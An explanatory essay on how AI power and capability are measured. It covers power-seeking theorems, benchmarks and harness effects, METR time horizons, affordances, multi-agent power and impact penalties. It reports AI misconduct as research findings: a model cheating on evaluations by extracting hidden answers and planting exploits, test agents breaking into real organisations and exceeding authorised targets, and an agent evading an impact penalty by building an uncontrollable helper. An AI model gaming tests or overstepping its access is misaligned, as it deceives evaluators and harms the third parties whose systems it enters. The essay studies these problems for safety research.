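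*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any process that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The process is *retargetable* from death to fruit if a fixed way of rearranging the settings turns every setting that leads to death into one that leads to fruit. For example, there are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility dies under two of them and eats fruit under the other four.

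The process doesn't have to maximise anything. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a process takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to fruit. A process that chooses death at every setting isn't retargetable. They prove that if every setting that leads to death has n rearrangements that lead to fruit, and none of these rearrangements coincide, then at least n times as many settings lead to fruit as to death.

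The result also depends on what the settings control. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose she will die unless she climbs down the ladder. If the settings reward actions directly, most settings favour one of the four fatal actions. If they reward later outcomes, most favour the ladder, because a living player can reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting over actions less worrying, though also less useful in practice.

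An agent's skill also affects whether it seeks power. DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, isn't good enough at exploring to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward for items elsewhere can make it leave. A method that explores several rooms might stay in the first if the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and leave to fetch the sword if we swap their rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, so the tendency to seek power would grow with ability. POWER doesn't measure this change, because it assumes the agent already follows the best policy. In 2022, they thought that the best policies for the agents of the day would have involved avoiding shutdown, but that those agents were harmless because they couldn't learn such complex plans.

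Turner later preferred the paper on retargetability to the one on optimal policies, because he thought it had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes.

But retargetability is a property of the training process, whereas seeking power is something the trained system does. The theorem compares the settings that designers could have chosen and doesn't show which ones they will choose. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would produce different internal goals, even if those goals don't match the rewards, and that some of these goals would require power. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument. He makes a similar complaint about a follow-up by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which he thinks supports claims about keeping options open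 and avoiding shutdown, but not about pursuing power.

Thorstad's broader objection, which he calls the wise fool problem, is that the theorems concern systems clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning that capture only a small part of human thought. This objection has less force against retargetability, which doesn't require any particular kind of thinking. A very sophisticated system could meet the definition, and so could a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6. However, a system that refused to disempower people under every setting would not meet it, just like the process that always chooses death. Neither theorem shows whether training can produce such a system, which is an empirical question.

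### How far a system would go

A system could seek power without seeking much of it. Thorstad gives the example that he hopes to be paid every month, but few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. The argument ends in catastrophe only if AI systems pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. The share of goals that recommend a move doesn't measure how much power a system would seek, because it counts a goal that slightly favours more resources the same as one that requires all of them.

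An early theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with this question more directly. As Thorstad explains, their agent moves resources between the regions of a model universe. It will strip the resources from a region it is indifferent to whenever this lets it achieve more elsewhere, and even from a region it cares about when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

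Thorstad replies that designers could give a large weight to the region where people live, so that the agent would move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had anticipated part of this reply. In their example, an agent that gives the human region a large weight still rebuilds much of it to suit its own values, and they think human preferences are too complicated to still be satisfied afterward. The weight therefore protects people only if the agent also values the right things within the region. Thorstad considers this an important concern but points out that the theorems don't establish it. They show what follows from a given set of weights, and we couldn't learn from an average over goals which weights a real system will have.

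### The powerful paperclip maker

A system that seeks a lot of power may still fail to get it or use it well. To judge its chances, we need to know how well this system would pursue its own goal from its current situation. In the earlier notation, this is V(agent, situation, goal) with all three inputs fixed.

In an online discussion of some experiments with POWER, a reader asked why anyone should average over reward functions. The reader said that a superhuman paperclip maker might be useless for every other goal, and we would still call it powerful. The researcher answered that such a system would begin by accumulating POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into a giant computer. This state has high POWER because it would also be a useful step toward making thumbtacks or safety pins. The system would then use up all its POWER making paperclips.

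The objection is about an agent and the answer is about the states it passes through, so both can be correct. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted goals, and the best policies starting from the giant computer would achieve an average of 0.8 across them. The paperclip maker achieves 0.9 for paperclips and nothing for the other 99 goals, so its average is 0.009. The giant computer is an excellent position even though the paperclip maker does very poorly on average. But neither average measures how good the paperclip maker is at making paperclips, which is what the reader meant by calling it powerful.

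The researcher also assumes that the best plan for making paperclips goes through the giant computer and that the system can find that plan. High POWER doesn't show that either assumption is true. For example, trade school had more POWER than college, but most people in the story still had no reason to go there.

At the end of the researcher's story, the system has turned everything into paperclips and has no more options than the agent in the cell. Its POWER is now just as low, even though it has achieved its goal. So a fall in an AI system's POWER could mean either that people have contained it or that it has already got what it wanted.

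A system could cause a catastrophe by achieving its final goal, but Tarsney mentions two other ways it could happen. People might lose control of their future, which could be a disaster in itself, or the system might harm them while seeking power. To estimate these two risks, we would have to ask how well the system could gain control or carry out a harmful plan, even if it never achieved its final goal.

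## Which measure claims about dangerous capability need

Someone who calls an AI system dangerously capable usually means that it could achieve a particular harmful goal, such as breaking into a computer network, from a situation it is likely to be in. This is a claim about attained value, V(agent, situation, goal), with the goal fixed and the situation at least roughly described. Most of the published evidence instead gives an average of the system's results over a set of test tasks.

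### Benchmarks and time horizons

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Like universal intelligence, it gives every agent the same tasks and averages each agent's results. But people choose the tasks, and they don't usually give simple tasks more weight. Most benchmarks also state the goal in words. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to Legg and Hutter's idea because players get no instructions and have to discover what counts as winning.

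Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so a plain average would overrate those tested on easier ones. Epoch AI therefore uses item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. In its simplest version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty.

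Suppose model A scores 73 per cent on an easy benchmark and 27 per cent on a hard one. On the standard curve, the benchmarks are then two units apart in difficulty, and A's ability is halfway between them. Model B takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50 per cent, which puts it one unit above A. We can predict that B would score about 88 per cent on the easy benchmark.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses such scores to forecast progress and to look for sudden accelerations. It is convincing about these uses, which need only a consistent way of ranking models over time. A claim about danger needs more detail, because two models with the same index score could differ greatly at finding security flaws, and that might be the skill that makes a model dangerous.

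METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses a different scale. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. This length is the model's *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs. The fair comparison is with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in that time.

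In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) adds that different conventions for timing people could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. A harder problem is that AI companies can train models on any task that a computer can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, testers would have to build tasks more realistic than those the companies train on, which METR considers difficult.

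These scores also leave out much of the situation. Each task supplies the files and permissions it requires, so the score doesn't measure whether the system would have them elsewhere. Test tasks rarely include an opponent, while an intruder on a real network may face staff who notice and respond. A system with a long time horizon might therefore do little harm, and a weaker one could do a great deal of harm if somebody gave it an administrator's password.

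METR considers some of this when it judges risk. It called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models. It based this partly on the model's estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and partly on the lack of important changes in the model's design, its training incentives and the resources available to it.

### How the harness affects the score

A language model needs a program, called a *harness*, to connect it to a task. In a game, the harness describes the current state to the model and carries out the action the model chooses. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness also controls how much of the model's earlier work to include in each request.

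In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

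The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Across six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to maximum, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the adapter.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with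 Astra support its explanation.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter to see how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it, so neither gives the one correct score. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent.

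Allowing for luck, a model's score with one harness is a lower bound on how well it can do on the tasks tested, because another harness might produce a better result. If a regulator had set a danger threshold of 20 per cent on the public games, Sol would have been below it with the official harness and well above it with OpenAI's settings, even though the model was the same.

A high score can therefore show that a model has a dangerous skill, but a low one may only show that the testers didn't bring the skill out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes the "proper elicitation" of a model's capabilities among the conditions for a valid assessment. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) also recommends consistent testing across models. The two aims can conflict, as they did here, because a harness that treats all models alike may not bring out the best performance from any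 of them.

A tester can also add so much support that the score no longer measures the model. In the extreme case, if the harness contained the solutions, any model that could copy them out would get full marks. In another of ARC Prize's experiments, Astra could write and run its own code. For one maze game it built a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

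### What counts as success

A score also depends on which results the testers accept. When METR began measuring Sol's time horizon in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same type of harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests its work had to pass. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

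| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the longest tasks.

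The three figures measure different things. An employer who wants the work done properly should count cheating as failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this account, an attempt with cheating is weak evidence for or against the capability, because the model was trying to do something else.

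Counting cheating as success has the opposite fault, because a model that finds the answer to a week-long task in a hidden file may not be able to do a week's work. The attempt does show that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system, which matters to someone worried about cyberattacks. It is probably best to treat these attempts as evidence about a separate skill instead of converting them into hours.

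METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, though METR says this review didn't change its conclusions. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating depends partly on the test.

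### What a system can do and what it can reach

In 2026, AI companies ran some security tests in what they believed were isolated environments. Mistakes in the set-up gave models internet access, and some models broke into the systems of real organisations. The internet access gave the models real targets without making them any more skilled.

A framework from the safety organisation Apollo Research provides words for this difference. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that a system's surroundings give it. They then define three sets of behaviours:

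- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any hypothetical affordances.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

A model in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it can't do so until somebody loads it onto a computer. A model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web can still get the sum by finding an online calculator. In a misconfigured test, the testers think the model's contextual capabilities are limited to the test environment when they extend to the internet.

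Contextual capability is close to the agent-in-situation measure, except that it is a list of behaviours rather than an average over goals. Reachable capability covers the boxed agent that already has a plan for getting out. Absolute capability resembles an agent measure, but taken literally its definition is too broad, because "any hypothetical affordances" could include an expert who dictates every step. Any system that follows instructions could then do almost anything a person could describe. Someone has to decide which kinds of help to allow, as ARC Prize had to do with harnesses.

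The framework doesn't place the harness consistently either. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and the programs that link models together as parts of the AI system, since these can change its abilities. They also list such "scaffolding" among the things that determine a system's affordances. Both descriptions are reasonable, but an evaluator has to choose one. Astra's two scores describe two agents in the same games if the harness is part of the agent, or one agent in two situations if it is part of the situation.

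Later frameworks disagree about what counts as an affordance and what counts as a capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats being allowed to run code as an affordance, while *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, gives executing code as an example of a capability. A report that a system's capabilities have grown may therefore mean either that the model has improved or that somebody has given it a new tool.

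Stix and colleagues also separate affordances from *permissions*, which are the actions a system is authorised to take. A system might have the technical access to read a social media site but lack permission to post there, or have permission to post but no access to the site. They define capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best elicitation and enough resources, which may differ greatly from what it can do in practice. One affordance can also lead to more. In one of their examples, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could give itself more computing resources or wider privileges. They also warn that future systems might persuade people to grant them more access.

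The right measure for a claim about danger depends on who controls the system's surroundings. If a company runs a model only on its own computers, with tools it has chosen, contextual and reachable capabilities are relevant. But if someone steals the model or the company publishes it, other people will choose its tools and harness. The company would then need to estimate what the model could do with the best support those people could realistically provide.

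We can't infer from any of these capabilities what a system will choose to do, which Sharkey and colleagues call its *propensities*. After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra never did. Astra did much better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same standard harness, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain Astra's result. The result is encouraging about Astra's behaviour in that test, but it doesn't show that Astra would be unable to cause harm if it went beyond its target or were told to attack.

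### Are heads of state the most intelligent people?

Confusing a system's skill with its access is one case of confusing intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that the world's most intelligent people must then be the leaders of its most powerful countries. Patel accepted the point and added that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

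His definition is almost the same as Legg and Hutter's, but their formula doesn't have this consequence because every agent starts from the same position, whereas a president's results depend on her office as well as her skill.

Patel argues that real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because they reward strategic reasoning so directly. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, though Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel claims that training models to be very good at valuable tasks such as coding isn't strongly correlated with power. He doesn't deny that AI could seek power, and he accepts that a machine could have a politician's skills and drives. But he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary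 commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

A reader of Patel's essay answered that people usually need one another to combine technical knowledge with social influence. An AI might have both, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals together. This is a good reason not to infer that a brilliant AI would be as harmless as a brilliant physicist. Testing a single copy also isn't enough, because the danger would depend on how many copies could run, how well they cooperated and what they could access.

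### Dividing by resources

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a way to separate intelligence from power. The forum post *Optimization* starts from his idea of optimisation power, here applied to outcomes instead of policies. We rank every possible outcome by how much the process favours it, then find what share of them rank at least as high as the one it brought about. Each halving of that share adds one bit, so a result in the top millionth scores about 20 bits. He suggests measuring intelligence by dividing this power by the resources used. Evolution has produced things that engineers still can't match, but it scores low on intelligence because it took billions of years and a whole planet. Dividing by resources also greatly lowers the score of a dictator who needs a state to get his way.

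Division gives strange results even in simple cases. A process that tries outcomes at random and keeps the best scores about 1.4 bits on average with one try and about 21 bits with a million. The one-try process therefore scores about 70,000 times higher per try, although both use the same mindless method. Without division, as one reader of the post observed, an exhaustive search usually scores highest, so the undivided score is no better as a definition of intelligence.

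Yudkowsky discussed a similar problem in a later post, after the economist Robin Hanson objected to dividing by resources. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per step, but the 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller, so the second mind is probably much better designed. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that dividing by total resources is "handwaving" and mainly a reminder to pay attention to them.

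It is also unclear how to add up the resources. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It estimates that electricity supplying the same energy as a player's brain would cost only 0.067 cents. Which figure we use changes a person's calculated efficiency by a factor of about 19,000. Market prices could settle some such questions, but not how to value a president's authority, which has no market price. Yudkowsky also points out that using market prices leaves the valuation to other people, who may do it badly.

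Another reader of the 2008 post said he might build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this is one reason he speaks of "optimization processes", since a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science. On that view, the workshop is part of the process that builds the vehicle. This is a sensible description, but we can't tell from it how much of the result to credit to the man.

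Hanson preferred an economist's *production function*, which describes how a system's output on a task changes with each input. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work when inputs and outputs are unique pieces of information, and thought he might have to settle for a partial ranking, in which one mind beats another if it does better with the same resources. Duplicate bridge uses the same principle. Such a ranking would settle many comparisons, though not all. Astra scored higher and cost less with the adapter than with the standard harness, so we can rank the two results without deciding how many dollars a percentage point is worth.

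For claims about danger, the undivided quantity matters more. *Optimization* points out that if an AI destroyed humanity, its victims would be just as dead if it were mechanical and "not really intelligent". The same is true if it used resources wastefully. Efficiency is still useful for forecasting, because someone deciding whether to give a system ten times as much computing power needs to know how much more it could then do. Hanson's production function suits that question better than a single ratio.

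### Is gaining power a sign of intelligence?

Even if power and intelligence are different, an agent's move towards a state with high power might be evidence that the agent is intelligent. Turner made this point in an online discussion of his theory, reasoning that nearly optimal agents tend to move towards such states and are generally intelligent. He was responding to a theory in physics that seemed to derive intelligent behaviour from a tendency to keep many future paths open, and he thought it had the causation backwards.

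The strength of this evidence depends on what other kinds of agent might have made the same move. Suppose we think an agent is equally likely to be optimal for some unknown goal or to choose between two actions at random. We then see it avoid a shutdown that would be best for only one goal in a hundred. An optimal agent would do this 99 per cent of the time and a random one half the time, so the chance that the agent is optimal rises from 50 to about 66 per cent. If the alternative to an optimal agent is instead a machine with a fixed rule never to touch the switch, we learn almost nothing from the move, because the machine would always make it and an optimal agent nearly always would.

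Seeing an agent choose an action that leads to more power can even be evidence that it is less capable. In Turner and colleagues' counterexample, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals, so an optimal agent would choose it a third of the time and a random one half the time. If we start out thinking the agent is equally likely to be optimal or random, seeing it choose that action lowers the chance that it is optimal from 50 to 40 per cent. Turner's remark holds where the move is optimal for most goals and a less capable agent would probably have missed it. It doesn't apply to someone who already had the power when we first saw her, such as an heir, because we never saw her do anything to get it.

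## Which measure to use for limiting an AI's power and protecting people's

Some proposals for making AI safe would limit the power of AI systems, and others would protect the power of people. If the total amount of power were fixed, these aims would be the same, because people would lose whatever an AI system gained. The ordinary definition of POWER can't be used to tell whether the total is fixed, because it measures one agent's position and treats everyone else as part of the environment.

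### POWER with several players

Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project Turner supervised, extends the definition to games with several players. Each player privately receives a goal, drawn from a distribution that all the players know, and then everyone acts at once. A player's strategy specifies what she does for each goal she might receive. To find her POWER, we hold the other players' strategies fixed, find the best she could do against them for each goal, and average the results.

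When you work on a project with a team, your POWER is highest if your teammates would carry out whatever you wanted and lowest if they would sabotage it. Turner at first thought of defining a player's power by assuming that everyone else would work against any goal she chose, but decided that this wasn't quite right. He and Stavrianos settled on a definition in which the other players' actual strategies are part of her situation.

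Their theorem concerns *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only if others lose. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. The two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

The proof uses the same subtraction as before. A player's POWER is the average reward she attains plus her average shortfall against the others' strategies. The attained rewards of all the players add up to the constant, so

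total POWER = constant + total shortfall

No shortfall is negative, and all of them are zero only at an equilibrium.

In matching pennies, a simple example, Maya and Dev each show one side of a coin. Maya wins a prize of 1 if the coins match, and Dev wins it if they differ. Each has only one goal, so there is nothing to average.

| Maya's strategy | Dev's strategy | Maya attains | Dev attains | Maya's POWER | Dev's POWER | Total POWER |
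|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always tails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads 70% of the time | Heads half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Heads half the time | Heads half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row Dev wins, but Maya could have won by showing tails, so the one prize counts towards both players' POWER. Opportunities, unlike achievements, can be counted twice in this way. Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners at chess, who both have the power to win because each makes mistakes that the other could exploit by playing optimally.

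Between the second row and the third, Maya stops favouring heads. Her POWER stays at 0.5, but Dev's falls from 0.7 to 0.5 because he can no longer exploit her habit. In general, as players improve, they have fewer of each other's mistakes to exploit, and one player's gain in POWER increasingly comes at another's expense. Stavrianos calls this tendency "power-scarcity".

A reader of the post thought this was obvious, since better play by one side in such a game leaves less for the other. Turner replied that the theorem had surprised him, because he had expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did. The reader liked the result more after seeing that a player's POWER doesn't predict whether she will win.

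We can't conclude much from the theorem about people and AI systems whose goals partly agree. Players with identical rewards can all gain POWER together, and Stavrianos suspects that each has as much as she could have in the best case. But this isn't true at every equilibrium. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if both keep right, 1/2 if both keep left and 0 otherwise. When both keep left, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1/2 even though both could have had 1.

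Holding strategies fixed also leaves out the power to change what others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off her steering wheel can force the other to swerve. Turner considers this a kind of power but says it is outside the scope of the definition. The omission matters for AI systems that might threaten or persuade people.

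### Two agents in a maze

Agents might compete for power even if their goals are unrelated. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) tested this with two simulated agents in a maze of 31 cells, with independently drawn reward functions. Agent H represents a human and Agent A a powerful AI.

Agent H learned the best policy for each of its reward functions before Agent A arrived, and the experimenters then froze those policies. Agent A learned its best policy for each pairing of one of its reward functions with one of H's frozen policies. This represents the assumption that AI will learn so much faster than people that human behavior is effectively fixed while it learns.

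The experimenters calculated both agents' POWER for each of the 961 combinations of cells the two can occupy, then measured the correlation between the two scores across these combinations. A negative correlation means that positions with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other.

| Agents' horizon | Both can occupy the same cell | They can't occupy the same cell |
|---|---|---|
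| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, but preventing the agents from sharing a cell made the correlation weaker at the short horizon and stronger at the long one. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they were next to each other and in each other's way. With a long horizon, Agent A could gain from trapping Agent H in a dead-end corridor. A's POWER was highest in the positions where it was close enough to do this, and H's was much lower there. Harris and simonsdsuo report that signs of this trap appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose somewhere above 0.9, but they don't show the data.

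The agents conflict even when they can walk through each other, because their rewards depend on both agents' positions. In one comparison from that version, Agent H's POWER was 0.680 with Agent A in a corridor and 0.653 with A at a junction, although H was in the same cell and just as free to move both times. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own position, the correlations in the first column would be exactly zero. People do care what AI systems do to the world, so the assumption that rewards depend on both positions isn't absurd, but the size of the effect depends on it.

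The two scores are also different kinds of measure. Agent A's score is a situation measure because it comes from A's best policy against H, while agent H's is an attained value because H uses policies that it learned without A and can't revise. H may score badly in the corridor partly because the position is poor and partly because H never learns to stay out of it. A person who had been trapped there once would probably take more care. To separate the two effects, one could let H learn again with A present and measure how much of its POWER returned.

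### Penalising an AI for changes in its ability

Even where an AI's gains aren't people's losses, its designers might want to limit its power as a precaution. In 2020, Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of additional goals. The designers choose these goals, which can be random. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each goal after taking the action and after doing nothing. It averages the sizes of the differences, multiplies the average by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward for its task.

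Suppose a cleaning robot can earn 0.3 by cleaning the open offices, or 0.5 by first taking a master key and cleaning all of them. If it does nothing, it could attain 0.4 on each of the additional goals. Ordinary cleaning would raise this to 0.42, and taking the key would raise it to 0.8. With a penalty weight of 1, ordinary cleaning is worth 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.28 and taking the key is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the robot does not take the key. The penalty applies to losses of ability as well as gains, which discourages the robot from breaking things it might need for other goals.

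Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in AI safety, objected that an agent could avoid the penalty by building a helper. The robot could build one whose only goal is cleaning and which ignores all later orders. An obedient helper would make the robot better at every goal, so the penalty would be large, but this one can take every key in the building without making the robot any better at the additional goals. If the robot's abilities would otherwise change, the helper can hold it back just enough to keep them level. The penalty therefore stays near zero, even though nobody can control the helper.

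The penalty correctly measures the robot's own ability here, but that is no longer the ability that matters. The designers could count the helper as part of the agent and penalise what the two can do together, but they would then need a rule for what counts as a helper. A machine that the robot built clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a program it slightly improved would, or a caretaker it persuaded to open the doors.

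Another reply is to score the situation by what the best possible agent could do in the robot's place. This doesn't close the loophole if the helper has locked the robot in a cupboard, because even a perfect policy can't do much from there. A situation measure covers only the actions available from one position, and the helper acts from a different one. The measure can also miss what the robot learns. If the robot reads the combination to a safe, it gains a new ability, but the best possible policy would have opened the safe anyway, so there may be nothing to penalise.

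A reader of TurnTrout's talk suggested instead measuring how well the agent expects it would do if someone gave it each goal. This measure would count what the agent learns. The reader imagined a button that grants omnipotence. An agent that takes one step towards the button would expect to take the remaining steps too, so the first step would already carry a heavy penalty.

The suggestion is partly circular, because the penalty and the agent's later actions depend on each other. The reader thought that basing the penalty on the agent's expectations could resolve this, but noticed another problem. If the first step towards the button is also the first step towards the agent's ordinary task, the agent may expect the penalty to stop it before it reaches the button. The step then looks harmless and incurs almost no penalty.

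None of these penalties measures what happens to people. If a helper locks the staff out of their offices, the staff are worse off whether or not the helper counts as part of the robot. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes the same criticism of attainable utility preservation, which measures lost options from the agent's perspective rather than what humans can do. TurnTrout had suggested in his talk that it might be important to judge AI designs by how they respect people's power in particular.

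### A measure of what people can do

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot whose only aim is to give people power. The robot considers a wide range of goals each person might have and estimates how likely she would be to achieve each one, without trying to learn what she actually wants.

A goal here is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as being home at six o'clock. Success is therefore a probability between 0 and 1. This puts all goals and all people on one scale, so nobody can dominate the total by having enormous rewards.

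For each goal, the robot predicts how the person would act. It assumes that she sometimes follows habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions, though not always the best one. The number β (beta) measures how reliably she chooses better actions. If one action is certain to succeed and another is certain to fail, she is e^β times as likely to choose the first, or about 20 times when β is 3.

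Her choices also depend on what she expects others to do. The robot assumes that she has fixed beliefs about other people, including the social norms they follow, and that some of these beliefs may be wrong. It also assumes that she expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this last assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make binding promises, and they don't claim that people think like this.

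Once the robot has predicted her actions, it works out her chance of success at each goal, using its own beliefs about what everyone will do, itself included. These can differ from hers, so a person who wrongly expects others to stop at a red light gets a lower score than her own beliefs would suggest. If p is her chance of success at a goal, her power is

W = log₂ Σ p²

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. Two goals that she can achieve with certainty give a sum of 2, so her power is 1 bit, equal to one free choice between two options. Four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give a sum of 1, so her power is 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable success count for more. A plain sum would have been 2 in both cases.

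This is an agent-in-situation measure, like suboptimal POWER, with a model of human behaviour in place of the function that turns goals into policies.

### Why optimal value would overstate people's power

A robot that protected people's optimal value would have little reason to keep them away from firing squads, because the undiscovered series of twitches would still count as a way out. It would also have no reason to keep their choices manageable. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many buttons to offer a person, where each button achieves a different goal. The table shows the results of their formula for a person with β = 3 and no habits.

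| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Power if she chose perfectly | Power on Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.0 bit | 0.9 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.0 bits | −1.4 bits |

If she chose perfectly, every extra button would add to her power, and the robot would offer as many as it could. With her actual error rate, the best number of buttons is about 19, and a thousand would leave her with less power than if the robot had picked one outcome for her. An AI that measured her power by optimal value would report a large gain while making her less able to get what she wants.

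This realism makes the score depend on an accurate model of the person. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so wishful thinking, particularly about how people behave. If the robot wrongly set β at 7, for instance, it would offer this person about 1,100 buttons and calculate that it was helping her.

### Sharing power between people

The robot also needs a rule for trading one person's power against another's. Let X be the sum inside the logarithm, roughly the number of goals that a person can reliably achieve. At each moment, the robot adds up 1/X for everyone and aims for a low total. Raising one person's X from 1 to 2 lowers the total by 0.5, while raising it from 10 to 11 lowers it by less than 0.01, so the rule gives priority to people who have very little power. A further adjustment discourages the robot from sacrificing power at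 one time for power at another.

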